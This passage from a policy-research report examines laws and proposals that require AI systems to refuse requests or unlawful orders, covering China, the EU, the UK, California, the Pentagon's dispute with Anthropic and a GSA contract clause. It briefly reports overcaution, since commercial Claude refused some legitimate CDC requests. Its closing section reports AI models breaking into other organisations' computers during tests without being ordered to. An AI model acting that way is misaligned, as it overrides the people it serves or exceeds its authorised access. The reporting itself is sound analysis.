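Governments have been far more willing to make AI systems refuse requests from the public than orders from officials. Between 2023 and 2026, China, California, Britain and the European Union all adopted rules meant to stop AI systems from meeting certain requests, without an AI disaster first. These rules concern content, but they are useful evidence about order-refusal rules because they show how large an event a legislature needs before it will require a machine to refuse anything.

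### A Chinese test with two halves

China's interim measures on generative AI require companies to show that their models uphold socialist values. Companies needed a way to do this, and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) provided one. It was issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Under its rule, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all other questions. A soldier's duty to refuse orders is similar, since it covers plainly unlawful orders and the rest are presumed lawful.

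To test this, a company writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. Eight of the risks concern socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The second bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history, its "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

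With samples of 300, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A model that refuses 297 of the forbidden questions but also 24 of the permitted ones fails. Without the limit on refusing permitted questions, a company could pass by building a chatbot that never discussed Chinese politics. In a separate test of the model's answers, at least 90% must be free of 31 listed risks.

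The result depends partly on luck. If the bank is very large, a model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 300. TC260 lets companies assess themselves and sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a company that tested this model on ten fresh samples would have about a two in three chance of passing at least once. Senior managers have to sign the assessment, which may discourage repeated attempts.

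TC260's document became the basis of a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The duty to refuse is still in the main text, but the 95% and 5% thresholds are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard is only recommended, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the interim measures are binding and require a security assessment before the release of any service that could shape public opinion. A company that ignored the standard would have to persuade regulators some other way. The standard's English translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

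An agency could adapt this design to government AI agents, with one bank of unlawful orders and another of lawful ones. The second bank would partly address officials' fear that software will obstruct them. But a 95% threshold would be much too low. If an agent carried out 5% of unlawful orders, and each attempt were independent, an official who tried 20 phrasings of an order would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

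### ChatGPT's release and the Party's older worry

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT prompted the interim measures. Five days earlier, on 25 November 2022, China had finished a rule on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, images and sound. That rule already barred companies from producing fake news and required them to review users' prompts and the results. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that after ChatGPT's release, Chinese regulators decided the rule was inadequate because they had written it with deepfakes in mind and it covered only services provided over the internet. They published a draft of the interim measures in April 2023.

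This settles the doubt about how to classify the interim measures. ChatGPT's popularity prompted them, so they are event-driven.

The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought might be impossible for a chatbot. Scholars and companies debated the draft, and the final version was significantly less restrictive.

The worry about online content predated ChatGPT. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traces it to a 2017 campaign against news apps such as Toutiao, whose algorithms chose stories that the Communist Party wanted to choose itself. Users' face-swapping videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes. Companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis".

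Public anger also changed the content of the rules. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms put drivers in danger, and within a year regulators had added protection for such workers to a draft rule about online recommendations. Supporters of order-refusal rules could similarly use a scandal to add a clause to an AI bill already going through the legislature.

China acted early partly because the state was protecting itself. According to Sheehan, the main goal of all these rules is information control, and the restrictions fall on companies and the public. The rules are therefore very little evidence of whether a government would require its own AI agents to disobey it. A model from DeepSeek, which helped draft the 2025 standard, complied with most of the direct authoritarian requests in Hall's test.

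### Europe's ban on AI-made sexual images

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits several practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Some of these bans restrain governments, but none requires an AI system to refuse an official. The Act also exempts military, defence and national security uses.

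The European Commission drew up the original list in anticipation of harm. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she became the Commission's president. While the Commission was drafting it, the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because the country's tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Commission published its proposal three months later. The scandal strengthened the case for the law, but it can't have prompted von der Leyen's promise, which she made eighteen months before the government resigned.

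In July 2026 the EU added AI-made sexual images to the list, this time after a clear trigger. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing tool, and within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. The research group AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* says the ban took a scandal, widespread anger from regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament.

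The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the widespread use of systems that make such images and to "nudification" apps, which had been around for years, but the regulation doesn't name Grok. The Commission had proposed the package of amendments on 19 November 2025, before Grok's update, to simplify the AI Act. The regulation also delays the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The ban therefore became law as part of a package that mostly loosened the Act, and the ban's supporters did not need to pass a separate bill. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The ban was to apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

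The ban covers AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with filtering the training data, blocking certain prompts and scanning the output. A company could therefore comply without its model refusing anything, if it removed the relevant images from the training data or if a filter caught the results. But most companies will use refusals as well, since the regulation's benchmark for safeguards is the state of the art.

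The ban that followed the Grok scandal seems better labeled event-driven than disaster-driven. The scandal violated the rights of a great many women and girls, but AI Forensics counted images, which doesn't tell us the number of victims, and the violation was less severe than, say, the unlawful detention of thousands of people. Readers who consider the scandal a disaster can count the ban as evidence that refusal rules follow disasters.

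### Two teenagers and a California law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, followed individual deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it and later testified for the bill at several hearings. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, then sent every member of the state legislature a letter about the need for safeguards, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The bill passed in September by 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

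The death toll was well below the threshold of dozens, so the law counts as event-driven. The sponsor himself described the law's link to the event, which makes it unusually well documented.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who mention suicide to a crisis line, but the company decides the rest. After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, but the law requires less than that. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for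 at least $1,000.

New York had already passed a similar requirement for a suicide protocol in its budget in May 2025.

News From The States reported that Newsom rejected AB 1064, a stricter bill that child safety advocates preferred. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill could amount to a complete ban for children. A company can easily prove that it has a protocol, but would struggle to prove that its chatbot will never say something harmful. An order-refusal law could fail for the same reason if it required proof that an agent would never carry out an unlawful order.

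### Possession in Britain, removal in the United States

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the Act also has an offence for generators of intimate images. The official text of UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks the child abuse offence as "prospective", so passing the Act did not by itself bring the offence into force.

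These offences only indirectly make an AI system refuse. They target tools built for abuse, not an ordinary chatbot that someone tricks into making such an image. According to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026), the Act also requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, which would be closer to a content-refusal rule.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also addresses an obstacle to testing. If a company tests whether its model will refuse to make an abuse image, and the model makes one, the tester has created an illegal image. Ministers can now permit chosen organisations to possess these tools for testing. It is easier to test whether an agent will refuse an unlawful order, since nobody is harmed if it obeys a fake one in a simulation.

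Rising reports of AI-made child abuse images, rather than any single event, prompted the British offence. Charities had been counting the images, and reports of them more than doubled in a year. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers cited a rise from 5 to 92 in the number of images showing children under three. This resembles DeLeo's account of early action, in which officials respond to an indicator. But the images were already doing harm, so the law falls between anticipatory and event-driven.

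In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 deals with the same kind of image once it is published. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Its supporters included teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The Act doesn't require any AI system to refuse to make such pictures. Other people may see a picture before it is removed, and a removal rule wouldn't help with an unlawful arrest or a cancelled prescription because there would be nothing to remove.

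### Early laws that leave refusal out

California and New York also passed laws about the most serious AI risks before any disaster. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

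Neither law contains a general duty to refuse. SB 53 could still make some refusals compulsory, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes, though each developer chooses what to promise in it. For example, a developer that promises its model will decline to help with biological weapons can't quietly drop that promise while the framework is in effect.

SB 53 addresses conduct similar to what worries O'Keefe and colleagues. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model that, acting without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A crime that an official orders and supervises would normally fall outside this part of the definition, because a human is overseeing it. The law also excludes risks from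 the federal government's lawful activity.

Both states enacted these laws by weakening earlier proposals. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's. Legislatures can clearly pass early laws on severe AI risks, at least when those laws mainly require companies to document what they are doing.

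### Do companies' own policies help?

In their written policies, some developers have gone further than any of these legislatures. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits them from taking illegal actions when they work as agents. On 22 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may decline openly, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight.

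This is an order-refusal policy, because it applies to the company that controls the system. It differs from an order-refusal rule in three ways. Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes. It covers Claude models on general release, so a model built for a special purpose may follow different instructions. Under it, Claude judges whether a use of power is legitimate, which is a broader and vaguer question than whether an order is legal. Some unlawful orders, such as one to falsify a single prisoner's medical record, may involve no attempt to seize power.

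Such policies could make a law easier to pass because companies that already comply have less to lose. For example, several leading developers had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud company similarly helped draft China's standard. Companies with strict policies may even welcome a law that imposes the same costs on their rivals.

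The Grok scandal is a strong argument against relying on companies' policies, because one widely available system with weak safeguards was enough to cause it. Hall's results also support this argument, since some companies' models helped with authoritarian requests much more often than others did. A law would mainly change the conduct of developers that wouldn't adopt such a policy on their own, though legislators could still conclude that it is unnecessary.

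The companies' consent matters less for government AI agents, though, because the government is the customer and has the most to lose from an order-refusal rule. If it dislikes a supplier's policy, it can demand a non-refusal clause or buy from someone else. Voluntary policies have probably made content-refusal rules easier to pass. They may make an order-refusal rule technically easier to implement, but they do little to weaken the executive branch's reasons for opposing it.

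### The closest thing to an order-refusal rule

| Law | Type | What prompted it | Time from event to adoption | Duty to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures, July 2023 | Event-driven | ChatGPT's release | 7 months | Yes, through the testing standard |
| EU AI Act's original bans, June 2024 | Anticipatory | No single event | None | No |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Event-driven | Fake nude images of schoolgirls | 19 months | No |
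| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Anticipatory | No single event | None | Only if a company's framework promises it |
| California's SB 243, October 2025 | Event-driven | Teenagers' suicides | 20 months after the first | Partly, through a protocol |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Anticipatory | No single event | None | Only if a company's framework promises it |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, April 2026 | Between anticipatory and event-driven | Rising reports of AI-made abuse images | No single event | Indirect |
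| EU ban on AI-made sexual images, July 2026 | Event-driven | Grok scandal | 6 months | Yes, unless other safeguards are enough |

The three anticipatory laws in the table contain no direct duty to refuse, while the laws that come closest to one followed an event. Eight laws chosen for their relevance can't establish a general pattern, and some of the labels are debatable. Still, the laws suggest that lawmakers may require refusal only after an event that shocks people, though that event can be far smaller than a disaster.

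Sexual images of children are also an unusually easy subject for early legislation. A ban on AI systems that make such images scores about 4½ out of 5 on the five conditions used earlier, compared with 2½ for order-refusal rules. The ban loses half a point because many small firms, not just a few large ones, make the tools.

None of these laws requires an AI system to refuse unlawful orders in general. The EU's new ban comes closest, but it covers only one type of crime. The safeguards it requires must work against foreseeable misuse both by members of the public and by organisations that deploy a system, which under the AI Act include public authorities. So if a city government told a commercial image generator to make a fake nude picture of a journalist, the system should prevent it.

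Texas comes close to a refusal rule with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The law forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the sole intent of infringing people's constitutional rights, but an official could almost always name some other purpose. It also applies to the people who develop or deploy the system rather than to the system itself, so it doesn't require an AI agent to refuse an unconstitutional order.

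An unpublished agency instruction or purchasing contract might still contain an order-refusal rule. The exceptions in public laws show how far governments are from adopting one. Britain's offence has defences for its communications regulator and its intelligence agencies. The EU lets authorities generate child abuse material where national law allows it for criminal investigations, and exempts national security from the AI Act. Some of these exceptions have good reasons, since police have to study abuse tools to catch the people who use them. But an order-refusal rule that exempted police and intelligence agencies would not cover many of the AI agents it was meant to restrain.

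## What rules followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Minab strike?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use it for two particular purposes. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and a strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The strike easily passes the threshold for a disaster, but the contract dispute, which killed nobody, has had the more visible effect on proposed rules. None of the main proposals would clearly make an AI system refuse an unlawful order.

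### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use these models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

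Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He defended the limit on weapons because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to operate them without human control. Both reasons apply even when the use is legal. Officially, both sides agreed that the Pentagon should not use Claude unlawfully, so a rule requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders would not have settled the dispute.

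Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over what the military lawfully does. On 9 January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

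Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted his order to the agencies. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The dispute was about two limits written into a contract, not about a machine that disobeyed officers. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its models. Lin's order does mention one case of a model refusing requests, outside the military. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

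### Two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

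In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government and refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought Claude shared this unpredictability with every other model, but two of the three judges in Washington saw it as a reason to defer to Hegseth.

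On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the statute covers.

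On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in effect after the September decision.

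If the September ruling stands, a company that trains its models to refuse unlawful orders takes a commercial risk, because the Pentagon could call the refusals a sign of unreliability. A statute requiring refusal would remove much of that risk. Every supplier would have to build the same refusals into its models, and the government would struggle to justify excluding a company for obeying an Act of Congress. The dispute therefore makes voluntary policies look less dependable and gives AI companies a reason to want a law. It also shows how hard this executive branch would fight such a law, since it went to such lengths over two contract terms it could have avoided by buying from another supplier.

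### The clause under which AI "must not refuse"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing across the federal government, published a draft contract clause on 6 March, a week after Trump's order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA's definition of outputs includes actions, so the ban on refusals would apply to agents as well as chatbots. The clause would override a company's own terms of use wherever the two conflicted.

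The ban on refusals closely matches the Anthropic dispute, but the draft is dated February, so GSA may have started writing it before the deadline passed. Other parts of the draft implement an earlier policy against ideological bias in AI.

Besides the democratic argument that Hall gives, there is a good practical argument for some rule of this kind. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask questions that a commercial chatbot would refuse to answer, and it should not have to negotiate with a software company each time.

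The clause is harder to apply when the order is unlawful. Suppose an official tells a tax agency's AI agent to pick the President's critics for audits, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to obey the law. The supplier could argue that the clause allows the refusal, because the ban on refusals is part of the government's licence, which covers only lawful purposes.

GSA could reply that the ban depends only on the reason for the refusal and doesn't mention lawfulness. No general federal statute requires an AI agent to refuse unlawful orders, so a developer that makes its agent do so is following a policy it chose. GSA did not define "discretionary policies", and a court might well accept its reading. A law requiring agents to refuse unlawful orders would end the uncertainty, because the refusal would no longer be at the developer's discretion. Congress could pass such a law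 without repealing the clause.

GSA added that the ban does not require a supplier to retrain its model or change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A supplier would probably have to remove filters and standing instructions that block requests, but it could keep any refusals the model had learned in training. Those refusals have limited protection, since GSA could suspend the system until the supplier fixed its "performance issues", and the agency could buy another system that refuses less.

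The draft doesn't name anyone to decide whether an order is lawful. In practice the agency that gave the order would judge first, and the Justice Department could overrule the agency's lawyers. The supplier usually wouldn't know about the order, because the draft limits its staff's access to government data. The system would have to keep a summary of its steps for the government, which could help an inspector find an unlawful order, though perhaps only after the harm was done.

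An agency and a supplier could also agree to change this part of the clause for a particular purchase. An agency head who wanted AI agents that refuse unlawful orders could therefore write that into the contract without waiting for Congress, but the next agency head could leave it out of later contracts.

Companies objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA issued a narrower one in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes several concessions:

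- The new clause covers only language models that process government data, and exempts those built into common products such as word processors.
- The government may use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract, rather than for any lawful purpose.
- A supplier gets written notice and a chance to fix violations of the rules on bias before it has to pay the costs of a cancelled contract.

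The firm's comparison doesn't mention the ban on refusals, so it is unclear whether GSA kept it. The narrower licence would help a supplier either way. If an agency bought an AI agent to answer taxpayers' questions, an order to choose audit targets would fall outside the contract, so the supplier could refuse it without proving that it broke the law. GSA took comments on the redraft until early August.

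Hegseth's instruction of 9 January applies to the Pentagon's own contracts, so it doesn't depend on any of this. It is also milder than GSA's March draft in one respect, because an "any lawful use" term stops a supplier from prohibiting lawful uses but doesn't by itself forbid the model to refuse.

### What Congress proposed

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded by trying to limit what the Pentagon may do with AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, described earlier, would prohibit some uses outright, and the Defense Department would be responsible for complying.

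Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 2 June, takes the same approach in more detail. Its main limits begin "The Department may not". The Pentagon could not use AI to select nuclear targets or, with some exceptions, to track Americans in the United States and compile files on them. It could field autonomous weapons only for a few purposes, such as shooting down incoming missiles. A senior official would have to approve each high-risk use in writing, and an identified person would need the authority and practical ability to stop the system.

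The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to report worrying behaviour to the Pentagon, including deception and unauthorised autonomous action. A model's unexpected refusal during an operation might count, depending on how officials wrote the guidance. A company that built law-following agents would want Congress to rule that out.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 8 June, comes closest to an order-refusal rule. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI in any way that violates the Constitution, federal law or the law of armed conflict. That provision limits the Department, but the bill would also set design standards for weapons that use AI to help decide on the use of force. Such a weapon would have to require a commander's independent review before attacking an unauthorised target or taking an unlawful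 action. If it could not complete an attack within its set limits, it would have to stop until people had reassessed the problem.

Suppose an operator orders an armed drone to fire on people who are not on the approved list. A weapon that met Schiff's standard would stop and refer the order to a "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over it. If that officer approved the attack, the design standard would not require the weapon to refuse. The attack would still be illegal, but the law would be enforced only afterwards.

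Schiff's bill is weaker than a rule requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, but unlike that rule, it would keep at least one person in place who might refuse. The President and the Defense Secretary are civilians, so neither can be the designated commander. An unlawful order from either would have to go through an officer who already has a legal duty to refuse it. The bill would also avoid the argument about whether software may overrule the President. Its weakness is that the designated commander would review their own orders.

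Schiff's bill has wide exceptions for cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, systems that only identify possible targets, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exception applies even to the ban on unlawful use. An AI agent that compiled illegal files on protesters without human direction would not be a weapon, so the ban might not cover it, even though another part of the same section prohibits that kind of monitoring. As written, the bill would protect people much better from illegal attacks than from illegal surveillance. The drafters may not have intended this, and an amendment could fix it.

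### The version that reached the defence bill

Standalone bills on military AI have poor prospects, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put AI rules into its draft of that bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

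The committee's text would require the Pentagon to ensure that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It also urges the military to "maximize uses" of AI.

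It would require autonomous systems to operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, which might support a refusal requirement. Read literally, that phrase would bar a weapon from carrying out a plainly illegal order. But the rest of the text gives people control over the weapon, and a weapon that refused its commander would be hard to reconcile with "ultimate human responsibility". Pentagon lawyers would probably conclude that the weapon has to obey its commander, who has to obey the law.

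The House version would require less of the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues. Trump had already ordered a rewrite of that directive on 5 June.

| Proposal | Who has the duty | What would happen after an unlawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | The Defense Department | The use might be banned, but the system need not refuse |
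| Gillibrand's bill | The Department; developers must report incidents | An identified person could stop the system |
| Schiff's bill | The Department, which must build weapons to a set standard | The weapon would stop for a commander's review |
| Senate committee's defence bill | The Department | An operator could stop the weapon |
| House defence bill | The Department | The Pentagon would decide in its own directive |

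All five proposals put the legal duty on people. Only Schiff's would clearly require that the machine itself stop because an action was illegal.

The House had passed its defence bill by 29 July, according to *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure* (Ioanes, 2026). In mid-October the Senate's latest version was still the committee's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it, and Liang thought the AI rules faced an uncertain path.

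This sequence resembles the pattern Kahn found after environmental disasters, when bolder bills lost moderate votes. The strictest proposals remain separate bills, while a milder one that both parties could accept went into a bill that Congress nearly always passes. If the Senate's language becomes law, supporters of order-refusal rules will have a statute to which they can try to add a clause in a later year.

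Liang attributes the Senate's new interest to unease about the Pentagon's changing AI policies. The main examples are Hegseth's January order and his treatment of Anthropic. If Liang is right, a law based on these proposals would be a response to events.

### The school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

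A strike killed about 120 children at the school, but AI's role in it is in doubt. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, although Trump had just ordered agencies to stop using it. In June, Amodei told an interviewer that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

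A human decision can mean very little at that speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets in parallel, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But if 20 officers had shared the work around the clock, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one officer's time, including any check on whether the building's database entry was still correct.

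Small error rates also add up. In a hypothetical campaign with 1,000 independent targeting decisions, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A campaign on this scale could therefore hit a school without anybody giving an unlawful order.

That possibility is the main obstacle to using Minab to argue for order-refusal rules. If the database listed the building as a military site, the order would have looked lawful even to an agent trained to refuse illegal ones, as it did to the misled gunner in Insco's hospital example.

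Supporters can reply that a law-following AI must also avoid illegal means, and that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify their targets. An agent that followed this rule might have declined to recommend a building as a target based on old pictures. But following it requires much more of a machine than recognising an obvious crime, and this part of the proposal has the least technical support so far.

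### Why the strike has not led to a refusal rule

Schiff's bill mentions neither Minab nor Iran. It would make the Pentagon report to Congress on incidents in which AI contributed to civilian casualties, and the Senate committee's text would require records of how weapons select targets. Both provisions would help after a strike like the one in Minab, but they are also standard parts of military oversight, so they are weak evidence that the strike inspired them. Legislators were certainly thinking about the war. The House committee held "politically charged debates" about it before approving its defence bill, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

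By most of Birkland's conditions, the strike should have focused attention, because it was sudden and killed many children in one place. Anyone could see that a school had been destroyed, but finding out whether software had selected it required records that the Pentagon holds, and officials knew far more about those records than the public did. Survivors at Minab could not describe how a database in another country had classified the building, as witnesses after Kafr Qasim and My Lai could describe the orders that soldiers had received.

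The war in which the children died also made it harder to restrain the military. The D.C. Circuit cited the "active military conflict" as a reason to leave in place the government's designation of Anthropic, which wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Members of Congress who supported the war had little reason to publicise its worst mistake. Unlike the passengers killed at Chatsworth, the victims were citizens of an enemy state and had no representative in Washington.

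The strike also supports several other remedies better than it supports requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders. People who blame stale intelligence will want rules on how often analysts must update their files, while those who blame haste will want more reviewers or fewer targets. Opponents of the war will say that it should not have been started.

The Minab strike makes it harder to say whether any later law was a response to a disaster. If Congress passed a law next year requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, it would follow a mass killing in which AI may have played a part, and some people would call the law disaster-driven because of the timing alone. So far, though, the proposals are much more clearly connected to the Pentagon's contract policy than to the strike.

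The Pentagon's findings could still change this. Supporters of order-refusal rules would have a much stronger case if a person or a program had identified the building as a school and the system still let someone go ahead with the strike, because a weapon designed to stop at that point might have saved the children. Evidence that the intelligence was merely old would do little for their case.

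## What did lawmakers propose after AI agents broke into real systems?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody died, and nobody has reported losses in the billions, so these were near misses rather than disasters. Members of Congress proposed several bills within two months. None of the main ones has become law, and none would clearly require an AI system to refuse an unlawful order.

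### Break-ins that nobody ordered

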